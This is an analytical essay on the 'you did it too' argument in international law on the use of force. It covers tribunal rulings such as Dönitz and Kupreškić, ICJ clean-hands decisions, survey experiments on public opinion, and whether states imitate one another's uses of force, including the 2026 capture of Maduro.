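### Four uses of the reply

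Suppose Ardia, which bombed Belland's missile factory, now condemns Corria for bombing Dorland's. Corria answers that Ardia did the same. It may mean any of these things:

- **A defence.** Ardia broke the rule, so Corria was free to break it too.
- **A bar to a claim.** Ardia has done the same wrong, so no court should hear its complaint. Lawyers call this the clean hands doctrine.
- **Evidence of the law.** Ardia said that its raid was lawful, which helps to show that such raids are lawful.
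- **An attack on credibility.** Ardia is a hypocrite, and nobody should listen to it.

Corria can't consistently use all of these arguments. It can cite Ardia's raid as evidence of the law only if the raid was lawful, but the defence and the bar both work only if the raid was wrongful. To attack Ardia's credibility, Corria only has to show that what Ardia did is inconsistent with what it now says. Putin kept the legal and credibility arguments separate in 2014, using Kosovo as evidence of the law and Iraq to attack his critics' credibility.

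Whether the argument works also depends on who is complaining. Dorland has bombed nobody, so Corria has no answer to its complaint unless Ardia's raid actually helped to change the law.

### What the judges decided about Dönitz

The most frequently cited tu quoque case is that of Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy in the Second World War. The 1936 London Protocol required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, and Dönitz ordered their crews not to rescue survivors.

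At Karl Dönitz's trial in Nuremberg in 1946, his lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan from the first day. Kranzbühler used American practice as evidence of the law and was careful not to accuse the Americans of a crime. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes him saying he wanted to show that both navies had interpreted the London agreement "in exactly the same way", which would make the German conduct "perfectly legal". This was shrewd, because all the judges came from Allied countries and had little patience with evidence of Allied crimes.

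The argument succeeded only in part. The judges did not convict Dönitz for attacking British merchant ships, since Britain had armed them and told them to ram submarines. But they found that he had broken the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning and by forbidding rescues. They declined to count these breaches in his sentence, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Old Magazine Articles' *Grand Admiral Karl Doenitz* reports the same outcome. Dönitz served ten years for his other crimes, which included waging aggressive war.

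The tribunal therefore held Dönitz guilty of unlawful submarine warfare but reduced his punishment because the Americans had done the same. Thomas Franck similarly thought that other states could treat a well-meant intervention as a breach with few consequences. The judges did not explain why they were lenient. They may have thought that the protocol had become uncertain once both sides ignored it, or that Allied judges could not decently punish a German for ignoring it.

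### The Yugoslavia tribunal's answer

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to deal with a much cruder version. On 16 April 1993 Bosnian Croat forces attacked the village of Ahmići, in central Bosnia, and massacred Muslim inhabitants. Lawyers for six accused men argued that Muslim forces had been attacking Croats in the same way. In January 2000 the trial judges dismissed this as "fallacious and inapplicable", and said that even proven attacks on Croats could never justify the one on Ahmići. They convicted five of the men. (An appeal later freed three of them, because of flaws in the evidence and the charges.)

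The tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), gives two reasons for rejecting the "you did it too" defence. The judges knew of no international precedent in its favour, and they thought it rested on a misunderstanding of the rules of war. Those rules protect individuals, and each state owes compliance to the international community as a whole, so one side's violations do not release the other. The judgment, in a passage reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, stresses "the irrelevance of reciprocity" to such obligations.

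These judges were considering how armies fight, not whether a state may go to war. Part of their reasoning does not easily apply to the ban on force, because that ban mainly protects states. But each state also owes compliance with the ban to every other state, and most lawyers regard it as one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement. There is also the practical objection that if one unlawful war released every other state from the ban, the ban would hardly have lasted beyond the 1940s.

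### Why one unlawful attack does not permit another

International law sometimes lets a state respond to another state's breach by breaking an obligation of its own. If a neighbour stops honouring a trade treaty, the injured state may suspend some of its obligations to that neighbour until the neighbour complies. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. It comes closest to making "you did it too" a valid legal defence, because it would be unlawful if the other side had not broken the law first.

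The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The injured state may act only against the state that wronged it, only to make that state meet its obligations, and only in proportion to the injury. Article 50 adds that countermeasures may not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force. The General Assembly had already declared in 1970 that states must refrain from armed reprisals.

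Corria's bombing of Dorland fails almost every condition for a lawful countermeasure. Corria was not the state that Ardia injured, Dorland had wronged nobody, and bombing is a use of force. Even Belland, the victim, could use force against Ardia only in self-defence, not as a countermeasure. In *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to an outside power, holding that nothing Nicaragua had done to its neighbours short of an armed attack entitled the United States to respond with force.

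Some lawyers would relax the ban slightly. Bruno Simma, by then a judge at the Court, suggested in a 2003 case between Iran and the United States that a state might use limited force against an attack too small to count as an "armed attack" under Article 51. He would allow only the target of such an attack to respond, and only against the attacker.

The same reasoning applies to Russia's complaints about Iraq. Even if the 2003 invasion was unlawful, it gave no other state a right to use force against Ukraine.

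### Clean hands at the International Court

Clean hands began as a principle that let English courts refuse to help a claimant who had behaved badly in the same matter. It stops that claimant from winning but does not make the defendant's conduct lawful.

The best-known use of the clean hands argument in a case about force is a dissent. In *Nicaragua*, the American judge Stephen Schwebel argued that Nicaragua's claims should fail because it had itself intervened unlawfully in El Salvador by arming the rebels there, and because its ministers had given the Court false testimony about this. Most of the judges accepted that some arms had reached the rebels through Nicaragua until early 1981, but did not think the evidence showed that its government was responsible for any later supplies. Schwebel also believed that the United States had been defending El Salvador lawfully. If he was right about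 that, the United States had not wronged Nicaragua and hardly needed the clean hands argument.

The United States itself made this argument against Iran, which had sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship after American courts and officials froze or seized Iranian assets to compensate victims of terrorism. American lawyers said that Iran had sponsored terrorism, including the 1983 bombing in Beirut that killed 241 American service members. In 2019 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) refused to dismiss the case on this ground, but left open whether Iran's conduct might provide a defence later. Opinio Juris' *Resurrecting the Clean Hands Doctrine and Mapping its History at the ICJ* (2023) took this to mean that states could still cite a claimant's unclean hands to argue that it should lose.

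The ICJ (2023) rejected the defence. It said that it had always treated the doctrine with "the utmost caution" and had never held it to be part of customary law or a general principle of law, and it noted that the International Law Commission had left the doctrine out of its list of circumstances that excuse a breach. But the Court decided the point on narrower grounds. The United States itself accepted that the claimant's wrong must be connected to its claim, and the Court saw too little connection between terrorism and a treaty about commerce and consuls. It then found that the United States had violated parts of that treaty, according to the Court's summary, *Certain Iranian Assets (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2023).

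A defendant could therefore still try the argument if its complaint closely matched the claim against it. Russia did so after Ukraine sued it in 2017 for failing to stop the financing of terrorism in eastern Ukraine and for racial discrimination in Crimea. Against the terrorism claims, Russia replied that Ukraine had shelled residential areas and had not carried out the 2015 Minsk peace agreement. It also called Ukraine's approach hypocritical, because Ukraine prosecuted ordinary people for doing business with the separatist republics while its own politicians traded coal and steel with them.

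In January 2024 the ICJ (2024) rejected the argument without examining any of these accusations. Russia had not raised it until March 2023, too late to object to the Court hearing the case, so the judges treated it as a defence to the claims themselves. They held that the doctrine "cannot be applied" between states once the Court has jurisdiction and the claim is admissible. This ruling went further than the one on Iran because it did not depend on how closely the claimant's wrongdoing was related to its claim.

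Lawyers still disagree about how much the judges settled. Opinio Juris' *Did the ICJ Wash Its Hands Out of the Controversies* (2024) argues that declining to recognise the unclean hands doctrine did not amount to rejecting it altogether, and that the judgment can be read in several ways. That is fair for other tribunals, but little seems to remain of the doctrine at the Court itself. The Court had already held in a 2019 case between India and Pakistan that unclean hands cannot by themselves make a claim inadmissible, and in this judgment it also ruled them out as a defence to an admissible claim.

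Russia did much better with ordinary legal argument. The judges accepted its argument that "funds" in the treaty on terrorist financing did not include weapons, which removed much of Ukraine's case. They did not need to decide whether Russia had used force unlawfully, because neither treaty in the case covered that question.

The only legal use of tu quoque with much chance of success is as evidence of what the law is, and it works slowly. Kranzbühler's argument depended on the American navy having acted lawfully, and a government that cites an earlier war as evidence of the law likewise needs that war to have been lawful. It must also show that other states accepted the legal claim behind the war. The invasion of Iraq fails this test because many of the states that now cite it say it was illegal.

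### How the reply affects public opinion

The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested whether "you did it too" affects Americans' opinions. In August and September 2021 they surveyed 2,452 adults, who read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign country secretly gave 60 million dollars to an opposition candidate in a French election. In the other, a country held refugees in violent, overcrowded camps and planned to deport them. In each story, the country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random, and the United States condemned it and threatened punishment.

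Participants then read the accused country's reply. Some read that it had no comment, and others that it denied the charge. The rest read that it had accused the United States of double standards. For the election story, the American misdeed was either meddling in at least 23 elections since 2000, meddling in as many between 1946 and 1959, or torturing terrorism suspects. For the refugee story, the recent example was the treatment of migrants at the Mexican border, and the older one was the internment of Japanese Americans and the return of Jewish refugees to Nazi Germany. Compared with no comment, the accusations had these effects:

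| American misdeed in the reply | Approval of the US criticism | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Recent and similar | down 18 points | down 10 points |
| Older but similar | down 13 points | down 9 points |
| Unrelated | down 7 points | no clear change |

Chow and Levin had expected the reply to work better for a friendly country, but approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the accusation and by 22 when Germany did. The effect seemed smaller for Turkey, though only in the refugee story, perhaps because participants already knew that Turkey had taken in many Syrians. The accuser's identity probably made little difference overall because participants did not have to trust Russia to believe something about their own country. The survey also told them that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation, an advantage that governments seldom have.

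Most of the measurable effect came from doubt about American motives. Chow and Levin estimate that about 32 per cent of the fall in approval came from participants no longer believing that the criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights, and only about 5 per cent from seeing the two countries as morally equivalent. Many participants complained of hypocrisy in their written comments ("Pot calling the kettle black", one wrote). People can doubt American motives and still believe that the foreign government behaved badly.

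In January 2022 Chow and Levin surveyed another 3,200 adults to see whether the American government could answer the charge. Some participants read a State Department reply that dismissed the charge as a distraction, some read one that admitted fault and promised or described reform, and some read one that defended the American record. None of these replies helped in the election story. In the refugee story, admitting fault recovered 11 points of approval, citing the 3.3 million refugees the United States had accepted since 1975 recovered eight, and dismissing the charge did little. Obama mixed admitting fault with defending the record when he answered Putin in Brussels in 2014, defending the Kosovo war and recalling his own opposition to the one in Iraq.

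Neither story involved an invasion. Chow and Levin suspect that Americans are more open to their government's excuses on human rights than on national security, and a war is closer to national security. If so, a past American war might be at least as hard to explain away as election meddling. But people who see pictures of bombed cities may care less about consistency than people who read about campaign money. Chow and Levin also said in *6+1 Questions* (2024), an interview on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, that they would have liked to survey American political elites but lacked the resources.

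### Excuses for an invasion

*Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) tested excuses for military aggression, and included some officials, but it did not test "you did it too". In September 2024, about 2,800 Americans read that an unnamed country's troops might have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties and dozens of civilian deaths. The accused government either declined to comment or gave one of three replies: it denied involvement and blamed separatists, called the rules on force obsolete, or said that an emergency justified defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists. Participants also read a story about a government imprisoning its opponents, and the main results combine the two stories.

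Denying the facts reduced support for punishment by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. Claiming that the rule did not apply reduced it by roughly a third of a standard deviation, over three times the effect of telling participants whether the country was a democracy. Calling the rule obsolete had no clear effect. Denials worked by making people less certain of what had happened, while claiming that the rule did not apply made them less outraged by it.

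Some participants then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body. Evidence that the government had invaded cancelled the effect of a denial, but a statement that terrorism did not justify the invasion only partly offset the effect of claiming an exception.

Morse and Pratt found much the same pattern among 285 foreign policy officials from nine countries. The sample is weak because only about 2 per cent of the people they contacted took part, and more than half of the participants were American. Officials from richer countries, such as the United States and Britain, seemed receptive to the claimed exception, while those from countries such as India and Nigeria did not. The difference was large but could have been due to chance.

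These results suggest that governments are wise to claim an exception to the ban on force, as they usually do, rather than attack the ban itself. Russia's denials over Crimea in 2014 could work only while people were unsure whose soldiers were there. In 2022 Russia claimed self-defence, a kind of justification that UN condemnation is less able to undo.

A government also has to persuade its own citizens. In an earlier experiment, Morse and Pratt (*Strategies of Contestation*, 2022) asked Americans about violations of the rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. Apologising, shifting the blame and attacking the rules all helped the accused government, but with different groups of voters. Putin delivered his list of Western wars to a Russian audience first, and it may have helped him most there.

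### What a past war is worth as a reply

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which one country invades another and then reminds the United States of its own invasion of Iraq. Taken together, existing experiments suggest that Washington would lose some public support for punishing the invader, and that the reminder would work better if combined with a claim of self-defence. Russia used both arguments in 2022, and Western governments still imposed very heavy sanctions. Any effect of the reminder was therefore small compared with the shock of the invasion, though it may have been larger in countries that were less shocked.

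Citing events from before 1960 cut support for sanctions nearly as much as citing recent ones, so the invasion of Iraq will probably remain useful to America's rivals for decades. The American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 has given them a newer example. Either example should work better the more it looks like the war the rival is defending, and a rival can make the two wars look more alike by describing both vaguely.

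The reply "you did it too" is weakest against an accuser with no comparable record. In February 2022 Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, Martin Kimani, condemned Russia's recognition of Donetsk and Luhansk, and in the same speech criticised powerful states, including members of the Security Council, for breaking international law. Citing Iraq would not have helped Russia answer him, because he had more or less raised it himself. American officials do not have that advantage, but they can let governments like Kenya's make the accusation first.

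## Evidence on whether contested uses of force are imitated

There is much less evidence that states copy each other's uses of force than that they cite them. A government can win sympathy by pointing to another state's earlier act even if that act had no influence on its decision. Counts of invasions and land seizures since 1945 show little sign that one leads to others, although experiments in China suggest that news of one invasion can make people slightly more willing to support another. When the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, analysts immediately disagreed about whether China or Russia would follow its example.

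### What would count as imitation

One state imitates another's use of force if it would have held back or acted differently without the earlier act. Imitation is slightly broader than behavioural precedent, in which the earlier act makes force more likely, because a state can also copy the timing, scale or method of an attack it was going to make anyway.

Citing an earlier use of force does not by itself show that a state imitated it, because governments often choose their examples after they have decided to act. The United States has fought enough wars that a rival can nearly always find one to cite. If NATO had never bombed Yugoslavia, Russian diplomats could have cited the US invasions of Grenada or Panama to justify the 2008 war in Georgia.

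Dates can rule out imitation in some cases, although an example may still embolden a government that has already made its plans. Copied details are evidence of influence if the task did not require them. The wording of Turkey's 2015 letter about Islamic State is evidence of this kind, but the bombing in Suruç explains the air strikes without any American example. States also act alike because they see the same opportunity. Many conquests happened around the two world wars, when the great powers were too busy to protect small states, and this would produce a cluster of conquests even if no state imitated another.

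Russia's conduct in 2008 shows how hard it is to test for imitation. Russia had supported Abkhazia and South Ossetia for about fifteen years without recognising them as states, and it recognised them six months after Western governments recognised Kosovo. Kosovo may have influenced that decision, but so may the war Russia fought with Georgia in those six months, which left it with little relationship with the Georgian government to protect. Kosovo is a more plausible influence on the recognition than on the war, but nobody can say whether Russia would have recognised the two regions if Kosovo had remained part of Serbia.

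### Counting seizures and first strikes

If each use of force made others much more likely, the total should rise unless something else held it down. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has collected data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, large conquests have become less common since 1945, but small seizures have persisted. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Now they more often seize a small area first and try to avoid a war, a strategy known as a fait accompli.

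In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman used fuller data than earlier scholars and found that attempts to take part of a state had remained far more common than they recognised. Those scholars had concluded that a norm of territorial integrity made conquest decline sharply after 1945 and almost disappear after 1975.

The shift towards small seizures could be imitation, if governments learned from each other that quickly grabbing a little land tends to succeed. It could equally be that big wars became too costly for everyone at about the same time. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, offer a third explanation. They argue that the economic or ethnic value of the land largely cannot explain these seizures, and that people more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". They trace many attempts to officers trying to advance their careers.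 This explanation doesn't require imitation, because an ambitious officer at a disputed border can seek attention at home without a foreign precedent.

Hanania (2013), in *Norms Governing the Interstate Use of Force*, was more confident in the rules, arguing that other states had generally punished classic invasions since 1945 and that no state had taken territory from another by force since 1976. He thought most leaders and their publics had come to regard such invasions as immoral. Russia annexed Crimea a year later. Altman's findings also suggest that the earlier record was less peaceful, though he includes failed attempts and very small places in his count.

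Hanania's observations about lesser uses of force have held up better. He found that humanitarian interventions and limited strikes in retaliation for terrorism may draw condemnation but bring no meaningful sanctions. If governments copy what others get away with, these acts should spread. A growing number of states claim a right to strike armed groups abroad, which fits that expectation, but Hanania studied which rules states enforce and did not test whether one strike led to another.

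Ryan Schildkraut's *Where There Are Good Arms, There Must Be Good Laws* (2007) used the Militarized Interstate Disputes database, a standard list of armed confrontations between states, to look for pre-emptive force, which a state uses because it expects an attack. Schildkraut, then a law student at the University of Minnesota, found that states had used pre-emptive force at a consistent rate since the UN Charter. He concluded that they had implicitly accepted a new customary rule in place of Article 51, and compared this to a speed limit of fifty-five miles per hour when everyone knows that the police ignore drivers doing sixty.

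Schildkraut's legal conclusion goes too far, because a state that escapes punishment for an attack has not thereby claimed a right to make it, and *Nicaragua* requires such a claim. The steady rate of pre-emptive attacks is more useful as evidence about imitation, since strong contagion should have produced a rising rate. Weaker contagion remains possible, because some governments may have copied a first strike while its consequences deterred others. Schildkraut also had to assume that he could identify pre-emptive attacks in a database of disputes, which is difficult when nearly every attacker says that it expected to be attacked.

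### Experiments on Chinese public opinion

Marco Rubio, then an American senator, said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine "becomes the model that China, Iran, [and] North Korea will follow". *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, 2024) tested a version of this idea in an experiment on the Chinese public, with 4,008 people in June 2022 and another 3,193 in June 2023. Unlike a count of wars, an experiment can show an example of aggression to some people and not to others.

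Participants read an extract from a real report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. One group read about a Chinese festival, and another read about the fighting in Ukraine. Two more groups read about the fighting and either Western economic measures against Russia or Western military measures in support of Ukraine. Everyone then answered questions about whether China should rely more on military force, both in general and to "reunify" Taiwan.

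On a five-point scale, reading about the invasion raised support for using force against Taiwan by 0.21 points in 2022 and 0.18 in 2023. Support for force in general rose by 0.17 points in 2022 and by 0.08 in 2023, a rise that could have been due to chance. Aksoy and colleagues estimate that reading the news raised support partly by making people more optimistic about military success and less hopeful about peaceful solutions. It also made them more willing to think that force could be moral. It hardly changed their views of how much a war would hurt China or how much foreign countries threatened China.

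News of the Western military response reduced the effect of the invasion, especially on support for invading Taiwan, but made almost no difference to support for milder military coercion. News of the economic measures reduced the effect only slightly. If Chinese leaders reason like these participants, arming the victim of an invasion discourages other invasions but does little to discourage blockades and threats.

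The experiment cannot separate the effect of Russia's example from the effect of reading about any war, because the comparison group read about a festival. The participants also already knew about the war in Ukraine, so the extract only reminded them of it. Above all, ordinary citizens will not decide whether to invade Taiwan. Aksoy and colleagues point out that Chinese leaders do worry about nationalist opinion, as when many people complained that the military response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 was feeble. Still, a shift in opinion of a fifth of a point on a five-point scale would hardly push a cautious government into a war.

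A foreign power's misconduct might even strengthen the rule it breaks. The political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones ran two survey experiments on how Chinese people respond to news of racial discrimination in the United States, which the Communist Party publicises. The news gave the Party substantial propaganda benefits, but he argues that such reports can also draw attention to human rights in places where censors normally suppress the subject. He was not studying war, but something similar may happen when Chinese newspapers cover American aggression extensively and explain at length why it is wrong.

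### When other governments' reactions settle the rule

Governments may be more willing to copy an act that others have accepted as lawful. *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) sorts states' reactions to a legal argument by splitting the argument into a "frame", the rule that a state gives as its justification, and a "claim", the action that it says follows from the rule. If one government tells another to stop waterboarding because international law forbids torture, the ban on torture is the frame and the demand to stop is the claim. Other states can accept both, reject both, or accept only one.

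| | States agree on the action | States disagree on the action |
|---|---|---|
| **States agree on the justification** | Norm clarification (Afghanistan, 2001) | Norm recognition (Iraq, 2002–03) |
| **States disagree on the justification** | Norm neglect (Libya, 2011) | Norm impasse (Kosovo, 2008) |

In the case of Afghanistan, most governments accepted, at least tacitly, both that a state could defend itself against a regime that willingly harboured terrorists and that the United States could attack the Taliban. The permanent members of the Security Council based their arguments about Iraq on the same text, Resolution 1441, but disagreed about whether it allowed an invasion or only inspections. *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, Stimmer's doctoral thesis (2019), reports that governments agreed on a no-fly zone in Libya but not on the rule behind it. Governments agreed neither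 on recognising Kosovo nor on the justification for doing so.

Stimmer thinks agreement lasts when it covers the justification, because states then expect one another to apply the rule consistently. As a rule of thumb, she looks for support from a third of all states, including any whose consent is essential. States can also agree to reject a proposal. In autumn 2002, for example, the Bush administration justified attacking Iraq as preventive self-defence, but France and others objected, and the administration switched to citing Resolution 1441.

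Glavind (2011), in *Can Great Powers Change Fundamental Norms?*, likewise found that the Bush administration changed the rule on states that harbour terrorists but failed to establish a right to preventive force. Others disagree about preventive force. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2014) calls it "a cascading norm" in its title, meaning one that spreads quickly once enough states have adopted it.

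Stimmer's framework explains changes in the law better than it explains imitation. The legal dispute over Kosovo ended in an impasse, yet Russia has cited Kosovo more than almost any other example. The United States dropped the argument for preventive self-defence but invaded Iraq anyway. Other governments' reactions decide whether a later state will have an accepted rule to rely on, and having such a rule matters most to governments that want to act lawfully. Stimmer also counts silence as tacit approval once an interpretation is becoming dominant. This is a generous rule, because many governments never respond to self-defence claims.

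Governments can also speak up for a rule more strongly while following it less. In her University of Tartu master's thesis, *Norm Contestation & Robustness* (2021), Emma Prins used UN documents to compare the strength of the ban on force in 2009–2013 with its strength in 2014–2018, after Russia took Crimea. She applied a theory by the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, who expect a rule to weaken when states deny that it is valid and think it may grow stronger when states argue only about how to apply it. Prins judged that Russia had mostly argued about how to apply the ban.

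She found that states believed in the ban more than before but complied with it less. The two changes were about equal, so she rated the ban's overall strength as moderately high in both periods. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate Russia's influence from the effects of other events. The decline in compliance is consistent with Crimea having encouraged imitators, but in the same years the United States, Turkey and others began bombing Islamic State in Syria, and none of them needed Crimea as an example.

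### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces struck Venezuela, seized Maduro and his wife, and took them to the United States to face trial. President Donald Trump announced that his government would "run" the country until a transition. For months beforehand the United States had been attacking boats it said were smuggling drugs, killing 123 people by its military's count. It had also blockaded oil tankers. Venezuela's interior minister said the January attack killed 100 people. The US government presented the raid as law enforcement, based on a 2020 indictment of Maduro for drug trafficking.

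*What Trump's Attack on Venezuela Means for the Region and the World* (Drezner, Heer and colleagues, 2026) contains first assessments made within hours of the raid. The political scientist Paul Poast thought the raid was illegal unless self-defence was interpreted extremely broadly. He compared it to the American invasion of Panama in 1989, which ended with the capture of Manuel Noriega, another ruler wanted on drug charges, and sensed that the administration was hoping for a repeat. If so, the United States followed its own precedent more clearly than any other state did.

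Another contributor, Alexander Cooley, predicted that the raid might lead Moscow and Beijing to consider pursuing their territorial ambitions more aggressively. He thought China might conclude that legal constraints no longer mattered and that the United States had tired of its alliances, including any commitment to defend Taiwan. He also recalled that Russia had for years suggested tolerating American intervention in Venezuela in return for control of Ukraine.

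China might attack Taiwan for two different reasons after the raid: because the raid made such attacks seem permissible, or because it made American help for Taiwan seem less likely. Only the first depends on precedent in the usual sense. The second would apply equally if an earthquake at home, rather than the raid in Caracas, had occupied American forces.

### Whether the raid makes an attack on Taiwan likelier

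Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Strikes on Venezuela Will Not Embolden China to Invade Taiwan* (2026) makes the fullest case against the prediction. It gives five reasons:

1. China has not been waiting for an American precedent. It has held back because it is not confident of taking Taiwan at an acceptable cost.
2. The raid is no model for China. The United States removed one man, whereas China would have to land hundreds of thousands of troops and govern 23 million people indefinitely.
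3. China regards Taiwan as an internal matter, so it never thought that the rules on sovereignty applied there.
4. The raid may make it harder for Washington to argue for defending Taiwan, but Washington would still do so if it saw a vital interest.
5. American allies would decide whether to help according to their own security, and would not refuse because of what happened in Latin America.

The first reason is convincing, and the China specialist Bonnie Glaser gives it some support in *Maduro Captured* (de Hoop Scheffer and Lesser, 2026), where she notes that corruption and purges are holding back China's armed forces and that Beijing believes time is on its side. But the reason doesn't justify the Council's conclusion that China is "neither more nor less likely" to use force than before. If China is weighing the consequences of using force, a change in how it expects the United States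 to respond could matter, and the raid may have led it to expect either a stronger or a weaker response.

The second reason applies to Taiwan as a whole but less so to its leaders. The Council expects China to try to remove them at the start of a war, and mentions that China has built a replica of Taiwan's presidential office at a training centre in Inner Mongolia. China evidently had the idea before the American operation in Caracas, though it may still learn from how the Americans carried it out. Taiwan may learn from it too, and now has an extra reason to protect its president and rehearse for his loss.

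China considers Taiwan an internal matter, so in its own view it has no use for a legal precedent. It might still use the Venezuela raid as a rhetorical precedent, to influence how other governments react to an attack on Taiwan. In *Regime Change in Venezuela*, a collection of reactions introduced by Stein and Holland, Shihoko Goto thought the raid very unlikely to embolden Beijing over Taiwan in the near term, but expected that it might help Beijing justify its claims later.

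### The South China Sea and Ukraine

Liss and Kim (2026), in a policy brief for the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy in Brussels, also doubt that the raid matters much for Taiwan. They focus instead on China's maritime disputes with countries it does recognise, such as the Philippines, Vietnam and Japan, and argue that the raid could either embolden or deter China in those disputes.

The American attacks on boats in the Caribbean could embolden China because they make its own methods look mild. Chinese ships have rammed other vessels and fired water cannon at them, but China's last armed attack in the South China Sea disputes was in March 1988, against Vietnam at Johnson South Reef, and it reportedly disciplined the commander responsible. Beijing might now gradually increase the violence and still seem restrained by comparison. Trump's talk of dominating the Americas and selling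 Venezuela's oil also suits the Chinese government, which wants dominance and oil in its own region.

On the other hand, the raid showed that Trump would use force with little warning, and there is some evidence that this worries China. In August 2020, a few months before an American election, Beijing reportedly told its forces in the South China Sea to be cautious so that "American hawks" would have no excuse to escalate. Liss and Kim think American allies have more to fear than before, since Trump has been willing to fight minor powers but has avoided military confrontation with China and Russia.

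A prediction that allows for both outcomes is hard to refute, but the maritime disputes are a better place to look for imitation than Taiwan. China has avoided lethal attacks in those disputes for almost four decades, so a change would be easy to see. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines has also set a clear threshold by saying that the killing of a Filipino serviceman by a foreign power would trigger his country's defence treaty with the United States. If China started shooting at boats and called their crews smugglers or criminals, the American example would be a plausible cause, whereas greater use of water cannon would continue an old policy.

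The raid could not have influenced Russia's decision to invade Ukraine, because Russia had already been fighting a full-scale war there for almost four years. It could only affect how long Russia fought, what terms it would accept, or whether it attacked somewhere else. Kristine Berzina, another of the experts in de Hoop Scheffer and Lesser, thought the raid could embolden Russia to violate its neighbours' sovereignty further. Emily Holland, who runs a programme on Eurasia at an American think tank, thought it unlikely to change Russia's maximal demands meaningfully, but thought it supported Putin's belief that powerful states may do as they like in their own spheres of influence.

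Aaron Stein, Holland's colleague, was more concerned about technique. In his account, American forces learned from the badly run invasion of Grenada in 1983, did better in Panama, and practised such raids for two decades in Iraq and Afghanistan before the Caracas raid. Putin tried something similar near Kyiv at the start of the 2022 invasion and failed. Stein suggests that America's adversaries may combine lessons from their own failures with what they have seen the Americans do. Such copying needs no legal argument, and protests from other governments would not stop it.

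### What Beijing and Moscow said

Neither China nor Russia welcomed the raid as permission to use force. China said it was "deeply shocked" and accused the United States of violating international law and Venezuela's sovereignty. Russia called the raid an act of armed aggression and urged all sides to settle their problems through dialogue. Philip Bednarczyk, who wrote on Poland for de Hoop Scheffer and Lesser, found Russia's response "more than a bit rich". He also noted that Trump's phrase "extraordinary military operation" was close to Putin's "special military operation" in Ukraine. Trump appeared to have borrowed the wording from Putin.

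China and Russia took the same position eight weeks later, after American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader. Their losses in Venezuela may explain their anger better than any attachment to the UN Charter. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Maduro in 2025, and China had lent Venezuela more than 60 billion dollars since 2007.

Russia's 2026 law on defending its citizens abroad may partly reflect a fear that Putin could be captured as Maduro was, but it is too soon to conclude much from either government's conduct. Nine years passed between NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and Russia's war with Georgia, and less than a year has passed since Maduro's capture.

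### Which acts are easiest to copy

Limited air strikes on armed groups are probably the easiest use of force to copy. Many states have the aircraft or drones, the attacker can stop after a single night, and other governments rarely impose sanctions. American allies and rivals have also used the claim that a host country is unwilling or unable to act, so another state does not have to invent a justification. Small seizures of land and harassment at sea are the next easiest to copy. They are easy to try, and the Chinese experiments suggest that foreign military aid to a victim reduces support for coercion less than support for invasion.

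The justification for capturing a president is far easier to copy than the raid. Any government can indict a foreign leader in its own courts and describe the attempt to seize him as an arrest. The raid itself takes excellent intelligence, highly trained troops and a target whose air defences do not work, and Russia's failure near Kyiv shows that an attempt without them can fail.

These judgements rest mostly on what governments stood to lose and what opportunities they had, because nobody has shown directly that one government used force because of another's example. Even cabinet minutes could mislead, since ministers who already want a war will mention any precedent that helps their case. Databases of conquests and first strikes also leave out governments that decided against an attack.

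## Has fear of setting a precedent held governments back?

Showing that a government held back for fear of setting a precedent requires a record of that fear as well as of the decision. A few such records exist, nearly all of them American. In most of these cases the United States used force anyway, but chose a different weapon, kept quiet about the attack or changed its legal argument.

### The cyberattack on Libya

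In March 2011 the United States was about to bomb Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces had almost reached the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council had authorised force to protect civilians. Libyan radars and missiles threatened allied pilots, so American officials considered hacking into the Libyan government's networks to cut the links between the radars and the missile batteries.

The fullest account of the debate is a New York Times report from that October by Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *U.S. considered cyberwarfare in Libya*. They wrote that administration officials and some military officers balked, partly because other countries, "in particular Russia or China", might follow with cyberattacks of their own. James Lewis, a cybersecurity specialist at a Washington think tank, told them that Americans did not want to be the ones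 to "break the glass on this new kind of warfare".

Officials had other reasons for deciding against a cyberattack. Senior officials called the lack of time "a central reason", since someone would first have had to map the Libyan network, find a way in and write the code. Officials could not settle whether the president had the authority to order such an attack without informing Congress. Some also did not want to reveal American techniques over what seemed a minor threat to the United States. American forces instead attacked the air defences with aircraft, cruise missiles and drones.

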